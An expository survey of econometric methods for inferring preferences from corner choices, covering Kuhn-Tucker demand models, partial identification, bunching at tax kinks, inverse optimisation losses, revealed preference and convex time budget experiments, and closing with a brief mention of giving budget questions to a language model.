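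The scale of ln θ can be estimated when the alternatives use up the budget at different rates. If an hour of A uses up two hours of the budget because of travel, the conditions compare utility per hour of budget, and θ must make up for a factor of exactly two. This known factor fixes the scale. Bhat demonstrated the cases with and without such differences using the vehicle data, which record the annual miles that households drove in five types of vehicle. When every mile counted equally against the budget, models with an error scale of 1 and of 2 had exactly the same fit. He then invented prices per mile that differed between vehicle types, and a test firmly rejected a scale of 1. This shows that the scale can be estimated in principle, but the result is not evidence about the households because the prices were invented.

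### What additive utility rules out

Bhat's utility function is additive. Each option contributes separately, so the value of another hour of A never depends on the hours spent on B. This rules out complements, such as a sport and the training for it, and inferior goods, which people buy less of as they grow richer.

A corner shows how much can depend on this assumption. Add a term δ ln(1+A) ln(1+B) to the ten-hour utility, so that a positive δ makes each activity more valuable to someone who does more of the other. After ten hours of A, the first moment of B is worth 1 + δ ln 11 instead of 1. The condition for staying at the corner becomes

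θ ≥ 11(1 + 2.4δ)

If δ is 0.5, a person who does only A must have a θ of at least 24, since they pass up an activity that their hours of A have made more attractive. If δ is −0.2, a θ of 5.7 is enough. An additive model could still give the corner its own probability in the likelihood, but it would use the wrong threshold.

Vásquez Lavín and Hanemann add interactions of this kind to Bhat's function. If every option has an error, the Jacobian no longer has a simple general formula and the likelihood has no closed form. They point out that only one integral remains, which a computer can easily handle. The number of parameters is a bigger obstacle. Their data cover 6,815 trips by 1,063 Alaskan anglers in the summer of 1986, with 181 combinations of fishing site and target species. A separate interaction for every pair, including each option with itself, would require 16,471 parameters. They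 used 13, which depended on whether two options belonged to the same fish group.

The additive model gave larger estimates of the losses from closing fishing sites, which is plausible if its restrictions hide some of the ways anglers can switch between options. The authors describe the differences as modest.

Interactions also bring back the problem Dong and colleagues raised with the Kuhn-Tucker approach, that the probabilities of all the purchase patterns may not add up to one. Dubé traces this to cases where the Kuhn-Tucker conditions have more than one solution for the same errors. The likelihood may then count some choices twice. The solution is unique if utility always rises with quantity and indifference curves are strictly convex. Additive functions such as Bhat's meet both requirements as long as satiation is present. More flexible functions need restrictions on their parameters,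 and some of these restrictions hold only over the range of prices in the data.

### Virtual prices and an application to fishing

Lee and Pitt obtained the same corner probabilities with a dual approach. It starts instead with an indirect utility function, which gives the highest utility a person can reach at given prices and a given budget. Economists can derive demand from this function without solving the maximisation problem. This allows flexible functions with interactions, such as the translog, which is quadratic in the logarithms of prices.

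The derived demands may be negative, as in the Tobit model. Lee and Pitt handle these with virtual prices. A good's virtual price is the price at which the person's demand for it would be exactly zero. If the actual price is at or above the virtual price, the person buys none. To find the demand for the remaining goods, the analyst replaces the actual prices of the unbought goods with their virtual prices.

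In the ten-hour example, an hour of B has a price of one hour of the budget. After ten hours of A, a person with θ = 22 is gaining utility at a rate of 2 per hour, while the first moment of B is worth 1 per hour. They would be just about to start B if an hour of it took only half an hour of their budget, so their virtual price for B is 0.5. For any θ, the virtual price at this corner is 11/θ. This is at most 1 exactly when θ is at least 11, so the two approaches assign the corner the same probability.

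Phaneuf applied the dual approach to 266 anglers who fished the Wisconsin part of the Great Lakes in 1989. He grouped their destinations into four sites and calculated the price of a trip from travel costs and the value of travel time. About 72 per cent of the anglers visited only one site, so more than half of the angler-site combinations had zero trips. In the fitted model, demand for a site rose with its catch rate (coefficient 1.88, p = 0.008) and was higher among anglers who owned a suitable boat (0.37, p = 0.002).

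Phaneuf used the estimates to put money values on changes to the fishery. Losing the South Lake Michigan site would cost the average angler about $1,960 a year, and losing lake trout at the three Lake Michigan sites would cost about $203. Anglers would pay only $6.30 for a 20 per cent rise in the rainbow trout catch. He considers this last figure too restricted, because the model holds each person's fishing budget fixed, which limits what they could pay.

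The estimated interactions between sites were less convincing, with two of the six pairs coming out as complements. Phaneuf had expected this for North Lake Michigan and Green Bay, because they are close together and their travel costs move together. He had no such explanation for South Lake Michigan and Green Bay, and suspected that the sample was too small for such a complicated model. The search for the best parameters was also somewhat sensitive to its starting point. Phaneuf estimated a loss of $203 from the disappearance of lake trout, while an earlier Kuhn-Tucker study of the same anglers found no significant loss. The earlier study entered the catch rates of the four species separately, whereas Phaneuf combined them into one index. Both studies treated corners in a way consistent with utility maximisation, but their results still depended on other modelling decisions.

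### More than one limit

Most of these models have a single budget, of time or money. A second limit, such as the earlier four-hour closing time or a cap on spending, can turn an apparently interior choice into a lower bound on θ. Suppose A costs $10 an hour, B is free, and the person has $60 that they can't use for anything else. If they spend six hours on A and four on B, the choice shows only that θ is at least 7/5, so it should contribute the probability m/(m+1.4) to the likelihood instead of a density.

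An analyst who knows about both limits can work this out for each observation. This is harder when people also value leftover money, because the analyst must then estimate that value too. In 2008 Bhat listed models with both time and money limits among the field's open challenges.

### Choices added up over time and across people

The likelihood also depends on what counts as one choice. The utility functions above explain variety by satiation, meaning that people turn to B because they have had enough of A. Dubé describes another explanation, which he and Igal Hendel have applied to shopping. A shopper buys for several future occasions, expects to want a single product on each, and so comes home with a mixture. Similarly, someone might spend two ten-hour days entirely on A and a third entirely on B. Each day's choice is a corner, but the total of 20 hours of A and 10 of B looks like an interior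 choice, and we would wrongly calculate θ = 21/11 from it. Recording each day separately would prevent this error.

Adding up choices across people similarly hides corners. Rodrigues (2026), in *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice*, studies markets where the analyst sees only total sales. Economists often assume that these totals fall in a straight line as the price rises, but a line fitted to the whole market lets some people's demand fall below zero, which real demand cannot do.

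If two shoppers would buy 10 − p and 6 − p units at price p, the formulas add up to 16 − 2p. At a price of 7, they give 3 and −1, for a total of 2, but actual sales are 3 because the second shopper buys nothing. The total formula needs a correction of one unit. If both shoppers would instead buy 8 − p, the total formula is the same, but at a price of 7 each buys one unit and no correction is needed. The correction therefore depends on how tastes vary between people, not only on their average.

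Rodrigues derives this correction from the Kuhn-Tucker conditions of each type of consumer. When some consumers' demand for a product falls to zero, they stop responding to small changes in its price, and their demand for other products adjusts. If consumers reach this corner at different prices, their kinked individual demand curves add up to a smooth market demand curve. If an analyst omits the correction, it ends up in the error term and biases the estimates.

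Rodrigues proposes estimating the model by simulating many consumers with different tastes and orderings of the products. The analyst solves each consumer's corner problem, adds up the results and adjusts the parameters until the totals match those observed in the market. Since the data contain no individual choices, the analyst must specify the distributions of both tastes and orderings in advance to obtain a unique correction.

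## What can be learned without trusting the assumed distribution

Inferring preferences from ten-hour days with a mixed likelihood requires assuming a shape for the distribution of ln θ. The interior choices reveal most of that shape if few choices are at the limit, but if most are, the estimate depends heavily on a part of the distribution that nobody has observed.

Suppose 80 per cent of a large population spend all ten hours on A, and ln θ follows a logistic distribution with scale s. If the median of θ is m, the probability of a ten-hour day is 1/(1 + (11/m)^(1/s)). This equals 0.8 when m = 11 × 4^s, so each scale gives a different median:

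| Scale | Median θ | Share of people who spend less than nine hours on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 5% |
| 1 | 44 | 10% |
| 2 | 176 | 14% |

The last column shows how the interior choices could help to estimate the scale, but only if the curve is logistic. A normal curve for ln θ can also put 80 per cent of people at the limit and 10 per cent below nine hours, but its median θ is 52 instead of 44. The data could also look the same if everyone at the limit had θ = 12, and the median would then be 12. Without an assumption about the curve's shape, we know only that the median is at least 11. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data would narrow the parameter only to a set of values.

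### People who are always at the limit

The problem is worse for someone who never makes an interior choice. If a person spends ten hours on A on each of ten days, the likelihood with a scale of 1 is (m/(m+11))^10. This rises towards 1 as m grows, so no finite value of m maximizes it.

An analyst can still estimate m by adding a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of m was before the data arrived. Suppose the prior for ln m is a bell curve centred on zero. If its standard deviation is 1, the most probable value of ln m after the ten days corresponds to an m of 24. A standard deviation of 2 gives 87, and 3 gives 180. The estimate also keeps rising with more days of the same kind, reaching 197 after 100 days even with a standard deviation of 1.

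We can draw a weaker conclusion without assuming a prior or a curve. If the days are independent and θ is 11 or more on less than 74 per cent of this person's days, the chance of seeing 10 ten times in a row is below 5 per cent. We can therefore be fairly confident that θ is 11 or more on at least about three-quarters of their days, but we can't say how far above 11 it is.

### Bunching at a kink in a tax schedule

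Economists face a similar problem when a tax rate changes with income. Suppose people pay no tax on income up to $40,000 and 20 per cent on anything above it. Someone who would earn another dollar if they could keep all of it, but not if they could keep only 80 cents, stops at exactly $40,000. People with somewhat different preferences stop there too, and this concentration of incomes at the kink, the point where the rate changes, is called bunching. Earning exactly $40,000 is a boundary choice whose normal cone is a wedge, so it shows only that the person would need to keep between 80 cents and a dollar for earning one more dollar to be worth the effort.

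Researchers want to know the elasticity e, which measures how strongly income responds to the share of each extra dollar that people keep. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, sets out the model that Emmanuel Saez used in 2010 and most later studies adopted. In this model, everyone has the same elasticity, but people differ in ability, η. A person taxed at rate τ on all their income earns η(1−τ)^e. In our example, the people who bunch are those with η between $40,000 and $40,000 × 1.25^e. They would earn more than $40,000 with no tax, and less than that with a 20 per cent tax on all their income.

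The elasticity thus determines how wide a range of incomes collapses onto the kink. The tax records show how many people are there, but to convert this number into a width, we need to know how densely their untaxed incomes would have been spread. Saez assumes that the density changes in a straight line across the range. If 5 per cent of people bunch at the kink, and the density on each side is about 1 per cent of people per $1,000 of income, the range is $5,000 wide and e is 0.53.

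However, nobody observes the density inside the gap. If it averaged 2 per cent per $1,000, the gap would be $2,500 wide and e would be 0.27. If it averaged 0.5 per cent, e would be 1. Both densities fit the observed incomes as well as the straight line does. Blomquist and colleagues made this argument in 2021, and Goff accepts it. Bunching is good evidence that people respond to the tax at all, provided that incomes would otherwise have been spread smoothly, but the estimated size of the response depends on the density assumed inside the gap.

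Goff replaces the straight line with weaker assumptions and accepts a range of answers. He also lets people differ in how strongly they respond. For each person, he considers the income they would earn if the lower rate applied throughout and the income they would earn if the higher rate did, with the higher-rate schedule adjusted by a lump sum so that the two schedules meet at the kink. He then estimates the average difference between the logarithms of these incomes among people who bunch.

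One of his assumptions is that the density falls as income rises, which is plausible because many kinks lie in the upper tail of the income distribution. This assumption gives only a lower bound on e. In the example, the hidden density is then at most 1 per cent per $1,000, so the gap must be at least $5,000 wide and e at least 0.53.

Another assumption, bi-log-concavity, gives both a lower and an upper bound. It requires the logarithm of the share of people below each income and the logarithm of the share above it to both be concave, which rules out sharp humps and dips. Goff also has to limit how much people's ranking by income may differ between the two tax schedules. If 60 per cent of people in the example earn less than $40,000 and everyone has the same elasticity, e is between 0.51 and 0.56 under this assumption.

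These bounds are narrow because only 5 per cent of people are at the kink. With 80 per cent of people at the ten-hour limit, the bounds there are wider. If the density of ln θ just below the limit is 0.16, as it would be for a logistic curve with a scale of 1, bi-log-concavity implies that the median θ is between 35 and 115. This range includes the logistic estimate of 44 and the normal estimate of 52, but excludes the population in which everyone at the limit has θ = 12.

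A researcher with a single dataset can test such an assumption only where choices are visible. Goff therefore suggests comparing the data with a reference distribution, such as incomes before the government introduced the kink. He extracted distributions from the graphs in 27 published papers, two-thirds of which presented a reference distribution. Bi-log-concavity failed in a minority of papers, often by a small amount and mainly when people were choosing something other than money, which is a reason for caution when applying it to hours. In the ten-hour case, the reference distribution would be the same people's choices on longer days.

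In practice, incomes often pile up around a kink instead of exactly on it because people can't control their income perfectly. Goff's method can allow for this, but doing so enlarges the hidden region and widens the bounds.

### Linear objectives and the cone at a vertex

Inverse optimisation usually does without a distribution of tastes. In the simplest problems, both the objective and the limits are linear.

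Suppose utility is c_A A + c_B B, and the place where the person does A closes after six hours. The limits A ≤ 6 and A + B ≤ 10 then meet at the vertex (6, 4). If the person chooses this point, the weights can be any non-negative combination of the vectors that define the two limits, as Chan and colleagues show for linear problems in general. These vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so any weights with c_A ≥ c_B ≥ 0 explain the choice, including (1, 1), (2, 1) and (100, 1). Even if we make the weights add to 1, c_A can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and repeated observations with the same limits don't narrow this range.

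A linear objective also rarely explains a choice between the extremes. If c_A is greater than c_B and both are positive, the person always chooses (6, 4). If c_B is greater, they spend all ten hours on B. Three hours of A and seven of B would be optimal only if the weights were exactly equal.

A point inside the feasible set, however close to the boundary, is not optimal for any linear objective except one with all weights zero. Chan and colleagues handle such points by moving them to the nearest part of the boundary and choosing the objective that points straight out from there. This always gives an answer, but often an unstable one. A diary entry of 5.9 hours of A and 3.9 of B is closest to the closing-time limit, so the inferred objective gives B no weight. An entry of 5.8 and 4.1 is closest to the limit on total hours, so the inferred objective gives A and B equal weight.

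More observations don't necessarily fix this. *Quantile Inverse Optimization* (Shahmoradi and Lee, 2019) gives an example with four observations in a square whose sides are 2.5 units long. Under the standard method, these observations imply that the person cares only about the second quantity. Moving two of them by 0.1 in each direction changes the result to caring only about the first, as does adding one outlier to the original four. The paper's method uses a chosen quantile of the errors instead of the total, so a few bad observations can't dominate. It searches for a set of objectives whose predictions all lie within a given distance of the relevant data.

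### Measuring how badly an objective fits

With noisy data, often no objective makes every observation optimal, so the analyst needs a loss function to measure how badly each candidate objective fits. Suppose a person's best choice is always eight hours of A, so that θ = 3, but every entry in their diary is off by two hours. Half the entries show six hours of A and four of B, and the other half show ten of A and none of B.

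Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, compare four losses that we can calculate for these entries. For an entry of six hours and a candidate θ of 3, they work as follows:

- **Kuhn-Tucker residuals.** Put the recorded hours into the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, choose the multipliers that come closest to satisfying them, and add up the remaining violations. The marginal utilities are 3/7 for A and 1/5 for B. They should be equal, so the violation is 0.23.
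- **First-order loss.** Treat those marginal utilities as constant and find the largest gain from any feasible move. Moving four hours from B to A gains 4 × 0.23, or 0.91.
- **Suboptimality.** Subtract the utility of the recorded choice from that of the best feasible choice. The difference is 0.24.
- **Distance from the predicted choice.** Solve the person's problem with the candidate θ, which gives eight hours of A and two of B, and take the squared distance from the record. Both activities are off by two hours, so the loss is 4 + 4 = 8.

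The next table gives the losses at the true θ for both kinds of entry, and the θ that minimises the average loss over a long diary.

| Loss | Entry of six hours | Entry of ten hours | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn-Tucker residuals | 0.23 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| First-order loss | 0.91 | 7.3 | 11 |
| Suboptimality | 0.24 | 0.50 | 2.7 |
| Squared distance | 8 | 8 | 3 |

Only the distance recovers the true value. The two entries are equally wrong in hours, but the other losses penalize the entry of ten more heavily. A longer diary would not help, because the proportions of sixes and tens would stay the same. The suboptimality estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If we fix the weight on A at 1 and estimate the weight on B, the ratio is 4.4 instead of 2.7.

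In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) prove that two earlier estimators have this problem in general. Keshavarz and colleagues' estimator minimises Kuhn-Tucker residuals, and Bertsimas and colleagues' estimator minimises violations of a variational inequality, the condition behind the first-order loss. Both are inconsistent, so they can converge to the wrong parameters as the data grow. Aswani and colleagues explain that these methods minimise a measure of suboptimality, whereas the noise acts directly on the recorded choices. The difference matters most in problems with constraints.

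Their alternative estimates the parameters and the person's actual choices together, by minimising the distance between those choices and the recorded ones. It converges to the true parameters if the noise averages zero and is independent of the choice, and if different parameters predict different choices in at least some of the observed situations.

This approach requires a lot of computation because each predicted choice is itself the solution to an optimisation problem. Aswani and colleagues prove that the combined problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time. The remaining problem is easy once the parameters are fixed, so an analyst can try many candidate values in turn, but they consider this practical for at most four or five parameters. With 100 candidate values for each of five parameters, there are ten billion combinations.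 They also offer a faster method that combines a modified version of the problem with nonparametric statistics.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues accept an approximation in return for speed. If the unknown parameters enter the objective linearly, minimising the suboptimality loss is a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently. They show that the first-order loss is at least as large as the suboptimality, which is at least a constant times the squared distance. A small suboptimality therefore guarantees a good prediction if the utility function is curved enough. With a linear utility, the constant is zero and there is no guarantee. The guarantee is also weak near the ten-hour limit, where rounding 9.8 hours up to ten loses almost no utility.

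One paper guards against noise by minimising the worst average loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the data. In its simulations, this often predicted new choices better than earlier methods did.

Neither approach resolves the ambiguity at the corner. If the record shows ten hours of A, all four losses are zero for every θ of 11 or more. Noise at the limit also violates the conditions under which the distance works. A person with θ = 15 always spends ten hours on A, so if the diary allows no entry above ten, any wrong entry must be too low. If the entries average 9.5 hours, minimising the distance gives θ = 7.

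### Sets of utility functions and fitting by expenditure

Revealed-preference methods do without a functional form as well as a distribution. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies them to radar systems that adapt to what they detect, but the theory comes from the study of shoppers. The data are a list of prices pₖ and chosen quantities xₖ. Afriat's theorem states that some increasing utility function explains all the choices if and only if there are numbers uₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that

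uₛ ≤ uₖ + λₖ pₖ·(xₛ − xₖ) for every pair of observations k and s

Here uₖ is the utility of choice k and λₖ is the multiplier on that day's budget. If utility is concave, switching from xₖ to xₛ adds at most the sum of each good's marginal utility at xₖ times its change in quantity. By the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the marginal utility of any good the person chose is λₖ times its price. For a good the person didn't choose, it may be lower, but the quantity can only rise from zero, so the inequality holds at corners without special treatment.

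The choices can fail this test. Suppose that, because of travel, an hour of B uses two hours of a ten-hour budget on Monday, and an hour of A does so on Tuesday. Someone who does five hours of B on Monday and five of A on Tuesday could have made either day's choice on the other day with five hours to spare. No utility function that rises with both activities is consistent with these choices.

When the choices pass, many sets of numbers usually satisfy the inequalities, and each gives a utility function that explains the data. The whole set is worth reporting because these functions can predict different behaviour. Krishnamurthy argues that a single estimate is not useful because any increasing transformation of a utility function leads to the same choices. This is a weaker reason, since an analyst can fix the scale by convention, as we did with the weight on B.

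Predictions from choices at a corner can depend heavily on the assumed utility function. Suppose someone has spent a thousand ten-hour days entirely on A and now has twenty hours. Afriat's inequalities allow any split, including twenty hours of B. If we assume the logarithmic utility function, the thousand days imply that θ is at least 11, so the person would spend at least 19.2 of the twenty hours on A. This prediction requires the functional form but no assumed distribution.

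The algorithm Preference Extraction and Reward Learning (PEARL) combines a revealed-preference test with a single fitted utility function. Grześkiewicz (2025), in *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes*, describes how it works:

1. Check whether the choices are consistent with some utility function, and scale the quantities down if they are not.
2. For the current parameters, find the cheapest bundle that is at least as good as the one the person bought.
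3. Compare its cost with what the person actually spent.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the difference, and repeat from the second step.

This loss is suboptimality measured in money, or in hours in our example, so it no longer matters which weight we fix at 1. It is still sensitive to noise. With the diary of sixes and tens, the loss is smallest at a θ of about 4, although the true value is 3.

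Grześkiewicz tested PEARL on simulated shoppers with a Cobb-Douglas utility function, which raises each quantity to a power and multiplies the results. One version of PEARL fitted the same kind of function, and another fitted a neural network whose output rises with each quantity and is concave. She compared them with seven standard prediction methods. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the best of these seven in every test. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in the predicted quantities.

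| Simulated data | XGBoost | PEARL, neural network | PEARL, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 goods, no noise | 1.984 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 5 goods, no noise | 0.291 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 10 goods, no noise | 0.299 | 0.052 | 0.027 |
| 2 goods, random noise | 1.857 | 0.238 | 1.679 |
| 5 goods, random noise | 2.107 | 0.830 | 2.664 |
| 2 goods, prices linked to tastes | 3.234 | 2.197 | 2.018 |
| 5 goods, prices linked to tastes | 3.846 | 3.065 | 4.530 |

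The neural network version beat every standard method. The Cobb-Douglas version did worse than XGBoost in both noisy tests with five goods, even though it had the right functional form. Concavity mattered a great deal. When Grześkiewicz replaced the network with ordinary ones that need not be concave, the error with two goods and no noise rose from 0.009 to between 15 and 24.

These tests don't show how PEARL handles corners, where a shopper chooses none of some good. The simulated shoppers had Cobb-Douglas utility functions, whose logarithm is a weighted sum of ln x terms, so they always wanted some of every good.

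### When a wide set is enough

The values of θ from 11 upwards form a very wide set, but they all predict between 19.2 and 20 hours of A on a 20-hour day. An analyst who only needs that prediction gains little by assuming a distribution to estimate θ exactly.

The same set gives much less information about how hard it would be to draw the person away from A. Suppose that, because of travel, each hour of A uses p hours of the ten-hour budget. With the logarithmic utility function, the person still does only A as long as θ is at least p + 10. The medians of 22, 44 and 176 from the start of this section therefore imply that the typical person would start on B once p exceeded 12, 34 or 166. All three figures come from the same 80 per cent of people at the limit and differ only because of the assumed scale. Without that assumption, the choices put no upper bound on the value of p at which the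 typical person would start on B, so reporting 34 with a small standard error would be misleading.

If a decision depends on that number, longer journeys can provide evidence, just as longer days can. With p = 5, a person who still does only A must have a θ of at least 15.

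## Budget experiments with people and language models

In a budget experiment, the researcher sets the limits and varies them. Each person divides an endowment, such as 100 tokens, between two uses, then does so again at different prices. For example, a token may be worth 20 cents in the first use and 10 cents in the second, and later the reverse. The researcher knows the feasible set for every choice, and a person who puts all their tokens into one use at some prices may split them at others.

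A budget can be divided between almost any two uses. Andreoni and Miller (2002) and Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) had people divide money between themselves and someone else. Choi and co-authors (2007) studied risk by having people divide a budget between two assets that paid out in different circumstances. In a convex time budget, people divide money between an earlier and a later payment.

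### From prices to parameters

Researchers often fit a utility function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

U = [a x₁^ρ + (1−a) x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two amounts, a is the weight on the first, and ρ, which can't exceed 1, describes how readily the person swaps one for the other. In a giving experiment, someone with a = 1 cares only about their own payment. Someone with ρ = 1 cares only about the weighted total, while someone with a very negative ρ prioritizes equality.

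At an interior choice, the marginal utilities are proportional to the prices p₁ and p₂, which gives

ln(x₁/x₂) = [ln(a/(1−a)) − ln(p₁/p₂)] / (1−ρ)

This is a straight line, so regressing the log ratio of the amounts on the log ratio of the prices gives ρ from the slope and then a from the intercept.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran such experiments with 347 Americans as a comparison for a language model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. For giving, their pooled estimates are a = 0.735 and ρ = 0.330, which imply that a person would keep 82 per cent of the money at equal prices. For two equally likely outcomes, the estimated weight on the better one is 0.618, where equal weighting would give 0.5, and ρ = 0.335. These pooled values may not describe any individual, since a mixture of people who keep everything and people who share equally can also produce a moderate average.

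### Zeros in a log ratio

The regression can't use a choice that puts everything on one item, because the log ratio is then undefined. The CES function can't explain such a choice either, unless ρ is 1 or all the weight is on one item. Otherwise, a first small amount of each item is always worth having, as with ln A in the ten-hour example.

A common fix is to replace each zero with a small amount, but the estimate of ρ then depends on that amount. Suppose a person values a dollar equally at both dates, so their true ρ is 1. One budget offers up to $20 early or $10 late, and another offers up to $10 early or $20 late. The person takes the $20 both times. For these same choices, the regression gives ρ = 0.91 if we replace the zeros with one cent, 0.87 with ten cents, and 0.77 with one dollar.

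A utility function like the one in the ten-hour example keeps the ratio defined because it uses 1+A and 1+B. But a choice at a corner gives only a bound on θ, and a regression would still treat that bound as the value of θ.

### Convex time budgets

In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) asked 97 students in San Diego to make 45 choices each, dividing 100 tokens between an earlier and a later date. The earlier date was the same day, a week ahead or five weeks ahead, and the later one was 5, 10 or 14 weeks after that. A later token was usually worth 20 cents and an earlier one between 10 and 20 cents. One randomly drawn choice determined each student's payment.

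Their main utility function, for payments c₁ and c₂ that are k days apart, is

U = (c₁+B)^ρ/ρ + βδᵏ (c₂+B)^ρ/ρ

B is background spending, the money a person would spend that day anyway. The daily discount factor δ measures ordinary impatience. The factor β applies only when the earlier payment is due on the day of the choice. A β below 1 means present bias, an extra preference for the present over any later date.

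Mistrust can look like present bias, because a promise of money in ten weeks is riskier than cash in hand. Every payment, including those due the same day, therefore went by cheque to the student's campus mailbox. Each student also received $5 at both dates whatever they chose, so taking everything else at one date did not spare them a second cheque. In a survey, 97 per cent said they trusted that the money would come.

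About 70 per cent of the choices were at corners. Of the 97 students, 36 made no interior choices, and the other 61 chose a corner about half the time. Andreoni and Sprenger estimated the parameters by a two-limit Tobit on the log ratio and by nonlinear least squares, which fits the amounts directly and treats corners as exact choices.

| Estimator | Background spending | Curvature ρ | Present bias β | Discount rate per year |
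|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | none | 0.897 | 1.007 | 37.1% |
| Tobit | 1 cent | 0.977 | 1.023 | 32.4% |
| Least squares | $7.05 | 0.706 | 1.026 | 24.6% |
| Tobit | $7.05 | 0.873 | 1.026 | 27.5% |

The $7.05 is the average daily spending the students reported. None of the estimates shows present bias, and the Tobit values of β are, if anything, slightly above 1. The lack of present bias doesn't depend on the estimator, because at a given interest rate and delay, students put about as many tokens on the earlier date whether it was that same day or weeks away.

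The curvature does change. If the return on waiting, 1 + r, rises by 10 per cent, the desired ratio of early to late money falls by a factor of 2.5 when ρ = 0.897 and by a factor of 63 when ρ = 0.977.

The Kuhn-Tucker condition for a single corner shows why background spending matters so much. Take a student who doesn't discount the future and who chooses $20 later when they could have had $16 early, a return of 25 per cent. They stay at that corner if

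((20+B)/B)^(1−ρ) ≤ 1.25

This requires ρ to be at least 0.83 if B is $7.05, and at least 0.97 if B is one cent. The student's choice gives a lower bound on ρ, but that bound depends on what the analyst assumes about the rest of the student's day.

### The dispute over the corners

Harrison, Lau and Rutström (2013), in *Identifying Time Preferences With Experiments*, object that under the theories in question, people should either choose one of the two boundaries or always choose strictly between them. They argue that methods that explain the average allocation ignore the 70 per cent of responses that were at a boundary.

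The objection is sound for the model without background spending, which can't produce the mixture of corner and interior choices that most of the 61 students made. With positive background spending, marginal utility at zero is finite, so the same person can choose a corner at a high interest rate and an interior point at a low one. Utility maximisation can then also justify the Tobit. If the error shifts the relative weight of the two dates, the log ratio reaches its limit exactly when the Kuhn-Tucker inequality begins to hold. The censored likelihood is then the same as the one derived from utility maximisation, but only for the assumed value of B. The objection applies more strongly to least squares, which ignores corners.

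Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2015), in *Measuring time preferences*, reply that the corners are an advantage. The main rival method uses price lists, in which people choose between a smaller early payment and a larger late one. Those choices show little about the curvature of utility because people cannot choose a mixture. If people choose only one payment even when a mixture is available, this suggests that their utility is close to linear.

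They tested this on 64 students and kept 58 for estimation. Each student answered time budgets with six options per question, price lists with the same dates and interest rates, and lists of lotteries. The price-list method estimates curvature from the lottery choices and gave ρ = 0.549, which makes an even chance of $20 or nothing worth $5.67. The time budgets gave values of ρ between 0.867 and 0.947, depending on the estimator. The lowest value came from a Tobit adapted to the six options, and its scale isn't directly comparable. At ρ = 0.947, the same gamble is worth $9.62. The present-bias parameter was again close to 1 with every estimator.

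Estimates from the time budgets predicted 75 per cent of the choices in those same budgets, while estimates from the price lists and lotteries predicted 16 per cent. A more telling comparison used new questions, such as the smallest addition to their earlier payment that a student would accept for giving up an extra $25 in the later one. The time-budget estimates predicted those answers better too. But the estimates from the price lists and lotteries were far better at predicting the lottery choices, so the curvature that fits choices over time doesn't seem to carry over to risk.

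These results rebut the objection that corner choices are uninformative, but they don't establish that utility is nearly linear. The researchers based their predictions on estimates from a log-ratio regression in which they replaced each zero with one cent, and any ρ close to 1 predicts corners. When they added the fixed $5 payments to the amounts, the fitted marginal utility of income fell at what they call "an unbelievable rate", though the comparison between the two methods came out the same way.

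Savings can also lead a student to choose a corner, however sharply their marginal utility falls. The student can take the whole later payment at 25 per cent interest and spend some of their savings now, which gives them the largest total and still lets them spread their spending as they like. Their choice then shows only that the experiment pays more interest than their bank. Both papers acknowledge this problem, but they cite an experiment by Coller and Williams, who explained the arbitrage to participants and still found that their choices varied widely. This suggests that outside finance doesn't fully explain people's choices, but it leaves open how many corner choices it produces.

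### Work instead of money

People can't save an hour of tedious work in a bank as they can money, so Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had participants divide tasks between dates. Reddinger (2024) reports in *Temptation* that their replication study, in which students transcribed blurry Greek letters, gave a β of 0.892. Reddinger also cites a meta-analysis of 28 time-budget studies by Imai, Rutter and Camerer, which found no present bias for money and an average β between 0.90 and 0.99 for effort.

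Reddinger's own experiment used 180 online workers who counted zeros in strings of digits. On a Monday, each worker divided 360 tasks between that Wednesday and the Wednesday after, at five exchange rates. The workers made the same decisions again on the first Wednesday, when the work was about to start. A worker with present bias will put off more of the work in this second set of decisions than on Monday.

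The workers differed in how likely their Wednesday decision was to be carried out. Most experiments randomly select one decision to carry out, so each has a small chance of taking effect, which may weaken present bias.

| Chance that the Wednesday decision counted | Estimate of β |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.009 |
| 20% | 0.921 |
| 50% | 0.679 |
| 100% | 0.581 |

The two lower estimates are less precise, and the difference between them isn't statistically significant.

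In 161 of the 897 decisions analysed, participants put none of their chosen work on the first Wednesday, and in 95 they put all of it there. So 29 per cent of decisions were at a corner, compared with 70 per cent in the money experiment. This fits the idea that people can smooth money, but not work, outside the laboratory, although the participants and tasks also differed.

Reddinger handles the corners with a two-limit Tobit, reasoning that a worker might ideally do a negative amount of work and so gain leisure that day. The direction of the result doesn't depend on this model. In the raw data, when at least one source of uncertainty was removed, more workers left themselves 10 per cent or less of the work once it was imminent. But because so much of the shift is towards the limit, the size of β depends on how the model treats zeros. Reddinger also tried different amounts of background work,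 which made little difference.

For money, the choice of estimator substantially changes the estimated curvature but barely affects the finding on present bias. The form and timing of payment seem to matter more for present bias. Andreoni and Sprenger suggest that a delay of a few hours between decision and cheque may have hidden it. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, sent money to phones in real time in an experiment with 494 people in Kenya and report evidence of present bias.

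### Language models as decision makers

Budget questions are easy to put to a language model. In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave them to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. The results are now useful mainly as a record of an early model, but the method is still in use.

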